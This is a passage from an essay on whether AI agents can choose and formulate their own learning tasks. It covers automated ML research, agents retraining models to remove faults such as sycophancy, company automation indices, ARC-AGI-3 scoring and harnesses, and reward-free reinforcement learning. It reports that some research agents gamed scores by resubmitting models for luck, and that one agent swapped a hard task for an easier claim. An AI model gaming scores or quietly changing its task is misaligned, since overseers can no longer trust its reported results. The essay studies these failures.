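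Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, narrowed the task further in his "autoresearch" project of March 2026. An agent tries to improve the training of a small language model, and each training run lasts five minutes. The agent may rewrite the file that contains the model and the training procedure. It may not change the data preparation, install packages or alter the evaluation (techntrek, 2026). The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent, according to Fortune (2026), so their benefit was not limited to the small model.

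| | MLE-bench | PostTrainBench | autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Win a medal in a given competition | Improve a given model on a given benchmark | Train a small language model better |
| Measure of success | The competition's own metric | The benchmark's score | Bits per byte of unseen text |
| Budget | 24 hours | 10 hours on one processor | 5 minutes for each run |
| Data | The competition's dataset | Left to the agent | Fixed |
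| Other choices left to the agent | Features, models and settings | Training method and settings | Architecture, training procedure and settings |

An agent that builds its own training examples, as in PostTrainBench, does level 5 work on Karmaker Santu and colleagues' scale. None of the three tests reaches level 6, where the software would help formulate the task.

### Repairing faults in language models

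Agents now label the data and formulate the loss function, two of the jobs in Etzioni's warning sign. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small language models to get rid of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These include deception, invented claims, obedience to disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else.

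Five agents work on one fault in parallel:

1. Other agents first write a survey of the research, which all five can read.
2. Each agent proposes a method and describes it in a short paper, including the loss function, the data and how to construct them.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checks the code against the rules. The agent may not use test questions, for example, or copy answers from a stronger model.
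4. The agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the new model, and the agent posts the result where the other four can see it.

This goes on for up to 48 hours. The score on each of three to five benchmarks is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, calculated like Asawa and colleagues' gain from experience. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so every benchmark has to improve. If a method lifts one benchmark from 0.40 to 0.70 and another from 0.60 to 0.68, the shares are 0.5 and 0.2, and their geometric mean is about 0.32. Methods that damage the model's general abilities are disqualified.

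For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result also partly reflects luck, since it is the best of about 150 scored attempts.

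They also compared 30 runs that began from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents were choosing among methods, though, and their choices were conventional. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed had the model learn from its own corrected answers, an approach that already dominated the research they had read.

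People chose each fault, defined it as a specific behaviour and selected the benchmarks, so the agents wrote loss functions to raise a score that somebody else had defined. In 2020, Etzioni could treat "formulate the loss function" as equivalent to deciding what counts as success, because the same people normally did both. These experiments separate the two jobs, since an agent can write an excellent loss function for sycophancy without assessing whether sycophancy is the fault most worth fixing.

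Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards when a fault has no benchmark, as will often be the case for new or rare faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious concern. Much of the research needed to make AI safe consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even with clear benchmarks, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

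### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without using a fixed score. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. Each group wrote down its paper's central question without hinting at the answer. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments to produce its own paper. The researchers graded the result as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

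One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data that a model such as TabPFN has learned from. In the hospital, this could happen when a new virus brings in patients unlike any in the records. People had selected the question and specified the detector's purpose, but the agent still had to make decisions about formulation: which kinds of change to study, which datasets to use and what evidence would show that a detector works.

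The researchers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personalities got a 2 and the one on the detector got a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But they chose poor ways to test those hypotheses, using small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. They also dropped promising hypotheses after weak experiments and never started over. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

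In the detector run, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on them all within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers who had set the question, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent had used its freedom to replace a hard task with an easier one. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they had required a paper and offered no way to decline, which may have encouraged the switch.

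The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Their own review program never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Chen and colleagues' agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so a difference in models cannot explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. The fixed score is the most plausible explanation. An agent with a score learns within the hour whether its last idea helped, and can keep it if it did. Without a score, the agent has to judge for itself whether an experiment was good enough to support a conclusion. But the two projects also differed in their harnesses and in the difficulty of their goals, and many human researchers fail to get a paper into NeurIPS.

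Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To check whether the harness was at fault, they repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

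### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies have published measurements of how far agents have taken over their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days' work for each day a person in the research organization worked.

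The definition includes the words "well-defined", so someone still has to define the work. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That share may understate the agents' part in planning, since a decision about what to work on can take one sentence while the code that follows takes thousands of lines. The data on interventions are easier to interpret. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

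Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index on 17 September. It rates pieces of work on a six-step scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Anthropic's research in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 90 percent of the work was at this level or above |
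| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26 percent |
| AL5 | Identifies a problem, works out what to do, and builds, tests and deploys the solution without people | None |

In February, the share at the "leads" level was below 1 percent. A high-level prompt leaves details open, so an agent at this level must formulate part of the task itself, though the index does not show how much. A short request to make a training program run twice as fast could count as AL4, even though its goal is perfectly clear. So could an equally short request to make Claude more honest, where most of the work is deciding what the request means.

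Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. OpenAI likewise used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. Such self-assessments call for caution. In May, the evaluation organization METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Its criticisms included the size and framing of the underlying survey. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that nearly all the evidence on this subject comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

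Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* gives more evidence about judgement. In one test, with the goal and the measure fixed in advance, Claude made a small training program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In another experiment, agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak and a strong model, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the findings did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

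Anthropic also compared the next steps that people and models chose in research sessions. The model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This is the most direct sign that models' research judgement is improving, but choosing a next step is mostly choosing how to pursue a goal that is already set. Anthropic still found large gaps in the models' judgement about which goals to pursue.

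### How much of Etzioni's sign has appeared

The companies' figures do not show that agents cannot select tasks. OpenAI's statement that people set its priorities describes how it runs its laboratory, and it might keep that arrangement even if its agents had excellent ideas. OpenAI does plan to change the arrangement somewhat. The automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028 would generate research questions itself, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*.

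Kirgis and colleagues' study is better evidence about ability, because the agents were free to formulate the problem and did it badly. Their first hypotheses were sensible, but they could not reliably judge which data would make a fair test or when a result was good enough. The hospital's managers need the same judgment when they decide whether to count deaths at home, or whether thirty days is the right period.

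Agents have clearly passed the limit of AutoML in one respect: they no longer need the data, labels or training loss in advance. Premise 3 is therefore true of AutoML but only partly true of agents. Apart from the cheating, agents formulate tasks fairly reliably when someone else supplies the final score, but they were unreliable in the few cases where nobody did. If the hospital gave an agent its records and asked it to predict unplanned returns within thirty days, the hospital could reasonably expect a competent model. If it asked only for fewer returns, the agent would certainly propose a definition, a dataset and a loss function, but the managers would have to check all three.

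## ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the goal is not stated

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, falls between tests that give an agent a clear score to raise and research questions that give it none. Every game has a fixed winning condition, but the player has to find out what it is. When the test was released, the best models scored 0.5 percent or less. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the software around it.

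### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt, as printed in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to submit a move, but not what the rules are, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

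One game, ls20, was already in a preview that the foundation released in 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes its levels. The player moves with four arrow keys. On the first level, the player must find an object that changes the shape of a key until the key opens the exit. The second level adds items that restore the player's limited supply of moves, and on the third the colour of the key matters too. By the eighth, the player can see only part of the grid. The only feedback is that the next level starts when the player succeeds, so anyone who finishes the first level has a good clue to what the others require.

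The foundation's designers tried to make general knowledge useless by leaving out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act on purpose. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

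ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models over the internet and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and their mechanics are deliberately different.

### Human players and the scoring rule

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means only that every game met this standard. An individual usually does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent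 under the scoring rule used for AI systems.

That rule rewards a player for needing few actions. The score for level *l* is

*S*ₗ = min(1.15, *h*ₗ/*a*ₗ)²

and the score for a game with *n* levels is

*E* = min[*C*/*W*, (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ)/*W*]

- *a*ₗ is the number of actions the agent took on the level. Reasoning and calculation between moves don't count.
- *h*ₗ is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. People who gave up are left out, so the baseline describes successful players.
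- *W* is the sum of the weights, 1 + 2 + … + *n*, and *C* is the sum for the levels the agent completed.
- An unfinished level scores 0.

The final result is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels, the number in the foundation's own example, although its design rules call for at least six:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | *S* | Weight × *S* |
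|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.3225 | 1.3225 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to about 6.63, and 6.63/15 is 44 percent. The other limit, *C*/*W*, is 10/15 or 67 percent, so it has no effect here. It would cap the score of an agent that completed four levels very quickly but never finished the fifth.

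On level 1, the agent beat the baseline by more than 15 percent, so the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, for a score of 132 percent. But the text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum for a level as 115 percent, which would make the game's score 43 percent instead of 44. The difference is larger near the top of the scale, where an agent can get a perfect score without matching people on every level. Under the formula, an agent that reaches the cap on the first four levels can take up to about two thirds more actions than people on the last level and still score 100 percent. Under the cap in the text, it can take only about a fifth more.

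Squaring heavily penalizes players who take many actions. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one who takes five times as many scores 4 percent. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline to save money.

### From half a percent to 99.9

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | Common to all models | 0.10 |
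| March | GPT-5.4 | Common | 0.20 |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Common | 0.40 |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Common | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Common | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Common | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Common (now called Standard) | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

Both Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the Claude Opus 5 figure comes from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. That post also lists GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent next to Astra's 99.9 percent, a comparison many news reports repeated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still about an eightfold improvement.

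The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100 percent, but that users complained of faults. The score would be a large improvement if it came from the Standard harness, but hardly an improvement on 99.9 percent if it came from OpenAI's own settings.

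### What the agent remembers between moves

Before each move, a reasoning model generates reasoning that the user doesn't see. OpenAI's staff investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the common harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its earlier moves and brief visible comments, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 would fit.

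Suppose the model works out on its fifth move that a blue square opens a door. Unless it writes this in its visible reply, it will have to work it out again on the sixth.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, replaced the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent use the same settings, so OpenAI argued that a test without them underestimates the performance customers get.

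ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness keeps the same two things. Astra's results show how much they matter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so how the rest of the history is handled probably matters too.

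The foundation gave every model the same bare interface so that it could compare companies on equal terms and measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who write the software around it, called a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment that shows why this mattered. Researchers built a harness while looking at three public games, and the foundation then tested it on others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another, because the harness contained strategies that suited only some games.

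This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hint about any game, and OpenAI states that the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The human testers could also remember their plans from one key press to the next. However, the prompt for the common harness told models that their replies would carry over, so a model with good judgement could have written its plans there. ARC Prize expects a future general AI to manage under these conditions, and will now publish results from both harnesses.

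The Standard harness is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems a fairer test of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, because in practice the system doing the learning would include its memory.

### Practice on lookalike tasks

The earlier versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used puzzles made of coloured grids. The foundation kept some puzzles private so that developers could not train on the answers. It now believes that companies' models undermined this protection by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such method, similar to Absolute Zero, in which a model trains on puzzles that it has invented and solved itself. After millions of these, few of the private puzzles would be truly unfamiliar to the model.

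The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave it grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colour code for ARC puzzles, so it had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. The test does not show how much of the model's score came from practice and how much from better reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, also concluded that nobody could separate these two causes for the largest models.

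For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published few games and made the private ones unlike them. It also tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. But it cannot inspect the training data of the commercial models it tests. Developers have known the format since the 2025 preview, and any of them could commission thousands of small grid games with hidden goals. OpenAI's assurance about the two settings doesn't cover what Astra was trained on. There is also a small risk of leaks, because the foundation sends the 55 games to a company's servers whenever it tests that company's models.

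Astra only partly meets Weng's condition. Its makers presumably did not know the private games, but they knew such games existed and what the controls and screen would look like. Its score is therefore good evidence that it can learn new games of a familiar type, but weaker evidence that it can learn types of tasks nobody prepared it for.

### Can a player win without understanding?

The games may also be too easy to win by accident. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that simple strategies can beat all 25 public games: ten with a single blind action, five with one particular action after a trial, eight with one action repeated between 50 and 200 times, and the other two with repeated presses or varied exploration.

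Liew does not say whether "solved" means finishing one level or a whole game, but his scores suggest it means one level. His own agent solved 4 of the 25 games and scored 0.2116, which is exactly 4 × 1.3225/25, so he gave each solved game the highest possible score for one level. Under the foundation's rule, an agent that finished only the first of five levels could get at most 1/15 for the game. Four such games out of 25 would give a total of about 1 percent, rather than 21 percent.

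Common sense also supports this, since a game with six levels takes at least six actions. For the eight games that supposedly need 50 to 200 presses, Liew gives human baselines of 350 to 1,843 actions, so the presses probably completed only the first level.

Some of the wins may not be real. Liew found that selecting a cell without giving its coordinates crashed 18 of the games, and that the software recorded the crash as a win. He says he excluded such wins from his agent's results. But in the game his agent solved every time, the software logged an error just before the win, and he could not confirm what caused the win. His random player solved no games with 200 actions in each, which is surprising if a single press is enough to solve ten of them.

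The foundation had screened the games against random play, which had to fail for a million steps on every level after the first. Its target was for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. First levels serve as tutorials, so the foundation accepts some lucky wins there. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of ls20. Liew is probably right that many public games have an easy first level, but he hasn't shown that anyone can finish those games without understanding them. His claim also concerns only the public games, which do not count towards official scores.

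Systematic search is a more serious threat to the test than luck. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that learns nothing. It keeps a map of every screen it has reached and heads for the nearest untried action. On the six preview games, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels, while a random player completed only a few. But it had up to 96,000 actions per game, and the preview ranked entries mainly by levels completed. Under the present rule, such a program would usually run out of actions or score almost nothing.

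Liew also reports a score of 0.30 for an exhaustive-search program in the foundation's competition. That would be more troubling than his claim about the public games, but he says in one place that the score covers all 55 private games and in another that it comes from a leaderboard that uses only some of them.

On the Provider Adapter with maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it clearly didn't win by trying everything. Its notes suggest how it did this. It wrote down the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its next steps in a shorthand it invented for each game. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded two steps of a plan for moving coloured parts. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected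 AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won.

### Working out a goal that someone else set

The foundation lists goal-setting among the four abilities that its games test, along with exploration, modelling and planning. It describes goal-setting as finding desirable states without instructions, partly from the agent's "own intrinsic drive". That description is too generous, because a designer chose the winning condition of every game and the prompt includes an instruction to win. An agent that decided to sort the blocks by size because that was more interesting would score zero, as in Weng's test with coloured blocks.

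The games do test goal inference. This is still a notable ability, since GPT-5 scored zero on a simple test of it in 2025. Astra also had to learn quickly and build on what it had learned, because later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The test does not require Astra to remember one game while it plays the next.

Formulating the hospital's problem would be harder in one respect than finding the goal of any ARC-AGI-3 game. A player who guesses the goal correctly sees the next level appear, but managers who choose to count returns over thirty days get no signal that they chose correctly.

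ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is general AI, although the foundation's definition, which takes human learning as the standard, might seem to fit a model that beats people at learning new games. TNW reported that co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize explains that the games have a narrow format and closed-ended goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, for which no designer could program a winning screen in advance.

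## How to test learning without human task selection

Testing whether a system can choose what to learn is difficult because a tester who sets a task has already made that choice, but without a task there is nothing to score. For example, if hospital managers ask a system to forecast infections, they will find out how well it does so, but not whether it would have thought of forecasting infections itself.

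Testers can keep human task selection from guiding a system's learning in two ways. They can let the system learn freely and reveal the tasks only afterwards, which measures how well it prepares for tasks it doesn't know in advance. Or they can let the system pick its own tasks and have people judge its choices later, which measures how well it selects tasks.

### Revealing the task afterwards

Suppose a delivery robot arrives at a hospital a week before it starts work. It can roam the corridors and try the lifts, but nobody tells it what it will carry or where. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this kind of situation as a problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes of *H* steps each and records what happens, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act.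 It receives a reward function, which assigns a reward to every action in every situation, and must calculate a good policy from its records alone. An opponent may even choose the reward function to exploit gaps in those records.

Their method has four steps:

1. For each situation, the agent pretends that reaching it is worth one point and everything else nothing, and learns ways to get there.
2. It follows the resulting policies in random order for many episodes and records every result.
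3. From the records, it estimates how likely each action is to lead to each new situation.
4. When the reward function arrives, it uses these estimates to calculate a policy.

The agent can ignore situations it could hardly ever reach. If the robot has at most a one in a million chance of getting into a locked storeroom, the room's contents make almost no difference to its expected reward.

Jin and colleagues also calculated how many more episodes are needed when the reward is unknown. Let *S* be the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and *ε* the permitted shortfall from the best possible reward. The number of episodes needed grows as *SAH*²/*ε*² when the reward is known, and at least as fast as *S*²*AH*²/*ε*², which is *S* times as much, when it is unknown. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, a robot with 100 possible situations would need at least 100 times as many episodes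 to prepare for every reward as to learn one known task. The extra episodes are worthwhile only if many tasks will follow or nobody can predict which one will.

In this setting, "arbitrary" means every possible reward. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the robot explores the same building in which it will later work, so what it learns about the lifts stays true whatever its task is. The guarantee also depends on having few enough situations to list, though *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) and *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) extended the approach to environments with too many. The robot is also given a complete reward function, so it never has to work out what "help the nurses" means.

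### What practice without a reward achieves

*URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), tried the same arrangement on neural networks. Each agent controls a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged walker or robot arm. It first practises for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, such as one for prediction errors. It then gets 100,000 steps with a reward for one of twelve tasks, four per body, such as standing, running or reaching for a particular corner. A score of 100 percent means the agent does as well as one trained on that task for 2 million steps.

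The best of eight practice methods reached 40 to 70 percent. When agents received exact positions instead of camera images, starting with no practice was often about as good. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer practice brought no improvement or made results worse.

A year later, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, came close to solving the benchmark from images:

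| Agent | World model | Practice without reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.7 |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | No | 28.2 |
| Disagreement | No | Yes | 39.0 |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.6 |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | 93.6 |

A world model predicts the results of actions, so it stays useful when the reward changes, whereas an agent without one mostly learns behaviour that suits its practice reward. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore kept the world model for the real task and discarded the network that had learned to estimate future practice rewards.

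They also tested agents that practised by acting at random. Methods that sought out surprising or varied experiences did better than this on the two walkers, but random actions were among the more effective kinds of practice on the robot arm. A high score after free practice therefore doesn't prove that the agent chose its practice well, and any test of task selection needs a control agent that acts at random.

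Newer methods try to shorten the second phase or skip it. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) aims to give an agent a set of behaviours that it can combine for any given reward in far fewer steps than its practice took. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes several ways to reuse what an agent learned without rewards, including one that builds a policy for a new reward with no further training. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) justifies the amount of practice by dividing it among all the tasks that might follow, much as the factor of *S* would suggest.

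URLB is a weak test of generality, since each body and its physics stay the same throughout. Two later experiments changed more between practice and test. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained an agent called ULEE in small grid worlds where it sets its own goals. One network looks for goals that the agent will find hard, another predicts how hard they are, and the agent trains on those of intermediate difficulty. The measure of difficulty is unusual because it allows for learning. The agent gets several episodes at a goal, and only the last few count:

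difficulty = 1 − (share of the last *K* episodes in which the agent reaches the goal)

If it succeeds in two of the last five attempts, the difficulty is 0.6, however badly it did before. A goal that looks impossible at first but becomes easy after ten minutes therefore counts as easy.

Pappalardo tested ULEE on combinations of goals, rules and objects held out of training. The agent received a reward when it succeeded but was not told the goal. ULEE outperformed learning from scratch and other ways of choosing practice goals. But the same generator produced all one million combinations, including the 100,000 held out. Pappalardo also had to decide what could count as a goal, such as a certain number of each kind of object in the grid, and acknowledges that this builds in a view of which behaviour is worth mastering.

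*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 517 people and five leading AI models on 43 grid worlds. Participants first explored a world with no goal, for as long as they liked, and could start over. They then did one of three kinds of task in an altered version of that world: filling in a hidden part of the picture, noticing when the rules had changed, or planning a route to a given arrangement. The people did much better than the models, and Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in exploring and in revising beliefs. Models have since improved so much on ARC-AGI-3 that the gap may well be smaller now. Participants also knew before exploring which kind of task was coming, so they could practise for it.

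| Study | What the agent learns after practice | Surroundings in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The exact reward function | Unchanged |
| URLB | A reward for its actions, over 100,000 steps | Same body and physics |
| Pappalardo | A reward on success, but not the goal | New combinations from the same generator |
| Warrier and colleagues | An explicit objective of a type it already knew | An altered version of the same world |

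People still define success in every row. Disclosing the task late keeps their choice of task from guiding the agent's practice, but it doesn't require the agent to formulate a problem.

### Judging what the system chose

Suppose instead that the hospital gives a system its records and no instructions at all. A month later, the system presents a project of its own, and people judge whether it was worth doing. Three standards seem necessary, and each can go wrong:

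| Standard | Who could judge | How a system could cheat | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Specialists who know earlier work | Reword an old problem or change its numbers | Compare the methods needed, not the wording |
| Difficulty | Skilled people who attempt the task | Pick something tedious that suits a computer | Let those people use ordinary software |
| Use to others | People who would live with the result | Write a persuasive report about a poor result | Judge the result after weeks of use |

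No single standard is enough to judge the tasks a system chooses. Predicting the last digit of every patient's telephone number would be new and very difficult, but pointless. Reminding staff to wash their hands would be useful, but hospitals already do it. Judges may also be harsher or more generous towards a machine, so they should see its choices mixed with projects that people chose, without knowing which are which.

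Judges also have their own interests. If the system found that patients return because the hospital sends them home too early, the managers who set that policy might call the project useless. Patients and nurses should therefore be among the judges.

A more basic objection is that people still select the tasks, only later. This is true if the system trains on the judges' earlier ratings, as a program that ranked Trane's questions for the hospital would. The objection is much weaker if the judges are new and the system knows nothing about their preferences. Scientists also have to persuade colleagues that their questions were worth asking, but that doesn't mean the colleagues chose the questions.

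### Other proposals

Dupoux and colleagues suggest borrowing two kinds of test from software engineering: unit tests, which check one part at a time, and integration tests, which check the whole agent. A unit test of System A would measure how few examples it needs to recognize new things, one of System B how quickly it adapts to a new task when rewards are rare, and one of System M how well it switches between ways of learning when conditions change. Integration tests would compare the agent with people, for instance by counting the attempts it needs to learn a new video game or the hours of speech it must hear to learn a language as well as a child does. This is a sensible way to measure learning speed, but someone else has chosen the game and the language, so the comparison would have to be combined with late disclosure to test task selection.

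Weng's proposal concerns which tasks to use. Weng (2004), in *Muddy Tasks and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development*, calls a task muddy if it is messy in many respects at once. His table lists 26 factors, from the size of the input to whether the goal can change. Each gets a value of at least 1, and the total muddiness is their product:

*m* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Weng multiplies the scores for each factor because a task that is difficult in only one respect is still fairly clean. With two factors, a task scoring 5 and 1 has a muddiness of 5, while one scoring 3 and 3 has 9. In the later version of the proposal, Weng warns against taking the numbers literally and measures a machine's intelligence by the muddiness and variety of the tasks it can perform.

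Total muddiness is a poor guide to choosing test tasks, however. Weng listed speech recognition and translation among the muddy tasks that machines of his day did badly. Machines now do both well, although the tasks are just as muddy and people still supply the goal. Four of the factors are more relevant: how hard the goal is to state exactly, whether it changes, whether the system's makers knew it, and how the learner finds out about it. To test whether a system can formulate problems, testers should choose tasks that are muddy in these four respects, even if the input is tidy.

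The 2019 Animal-AI competition introduced tests that adapt animal experiments for simulated agents. An agent might have to go around a transparent barrier to reach food, or remember where food went when it rolled out of sight. Entrants knew the arena and the kinds of objects in it, but the organizers kept the tests secret. The goal never changed, so the tests measure whether an agent can find new ways to reach a familiar goal.

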